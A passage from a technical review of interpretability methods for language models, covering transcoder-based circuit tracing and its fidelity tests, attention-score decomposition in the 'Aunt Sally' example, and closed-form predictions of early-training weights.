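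With attention patterns and LayerNorm scales frozen, a feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, as in the equation above. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a graph from the input tokens to the predicted token, with error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They then remove the least important nodes. With their usual settings, this reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

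In one example, a prompt gives an 18-layer model the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model predicts the rest, "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed into the prediction.

The fidelity of the method depends on which version one tests:

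| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace all MLPs in the 18-layer model, with no correction for errors | Same top prediction in 50% of cases |
| Add the error terms and freeze attention for one text | Exact match, by construction |
| Compare a feature's influence on another in the graph with the real effect of removing it | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Change a feature and compare the effects one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8, normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

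The 50 per cent figure comes from a fairly hard test, which used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The exact match in the second row is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms make up any difference. The last two rows are more informative because they test what happens when something changes. In the last test, the errors grow considerably over further layers, and the size of an effect becomes less reliable than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly caused by freezing the LayerNorm scales.

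Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small. The transcoder had 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active on a typical token, and reached 59 per cent token accuracy. Goodfire tested it on a prompt about a war that began in 1711 and ended later that century. Earlier research had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Some of the transcoder's features instead promote large numbers regardless of the starting year, so such a feature would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The features seem to divide the task differently from the neurons they replaced, or to depend on one another to compare the years.

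A transcoder also has weights between its features that don't depend on any text. These are the nearest equivalent to a weights-only formula for deep layers. Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to read, partly because many of the connections play no real role, and partly because the weights omit all effects that pass through attention. The weights made sense when the researchers looked only at features active on two-digit addition.

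### Explaining the frozen patterns

The frozen account covers what each head moved, but not why it attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out why the model attended there, which was the important step: "Sally" had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this kind of omission made their graphs essentially useless.

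Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this problem by breaking down the attention scores. If one writes the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus bias and error terms:

$$s_{n,i}=\sum_f\sum_g a_f(n)\,a_g(i)\;v_f^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_g+\dots$$

Here $v_f$ and $v_g$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. In the first layer of GPT-2, the only components are token and position embeddings, so the same expansion gives the terms that Kamoda and colleagues calculated.

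For "Aunt Sally", the most relevant heads combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from these heads' keys, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted names typical of aunts.

This method explains the attention scores but not the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other token has a low score, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also had to use features of the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. $W_{QK}$ also changes with distance when a model uses rotary embeddings.

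Other researchers look for the parts of the residual stream that control attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that some components write and attention heads later read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained, which shows how far one can trust the explanation.

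### Deriving the weights from the training text

All these methods take the trained weights as given. Im and colleagues instead ask what weights training should produce. They study models with attention but no MLP, and calculate the largest term of each weight matrix's gradient at the start of training. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix $W_O$, which here turns the residual stream into predictions, and the value matrix $V$ of every layer are close to

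$$W_O\approx s\,\eta\,\bar B\qquad\qquad V\approx\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}$$

The matrix $\bar B$ records how often each token directly follows another, and $\bar\Phi$ records how often each token occurs anywhere earlier in the text, both relative to a baseline. The value matrix grows more slowly because its gradient passes through the output matrix, which starts near zero. The matrix that determines attention scores grows even more slowly, scaling as $\eta^4$.

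If these formulas hold, the value matrix produces similar outputs for tokens that are followed by similar words. That could explain why a neuron's token list is often about one topic. It would also give another reason to compare real neurons' lists with those of random directions.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a small learning rate, the cosine between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 at the end, after the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The match lasted much longer than the theorem guarantees, since its conditions allow only about five steps for this model at the small learning rate.

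The evidence for a full language model is less direct. Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and several heads per layer, so its weights don't correspond one to one with those in the theorem. Im and colleagues compared the token similarities that the closed forms predict with those inside the model at different points in training. Early in training, the two agreed closely in every layer, except in the first layer's attention. The model later diverged from the predictions, starting with its earlier layers. The closed forms may therefore help explain how token lists first take shape, but can't replace the trained weights in a neuron's formula.
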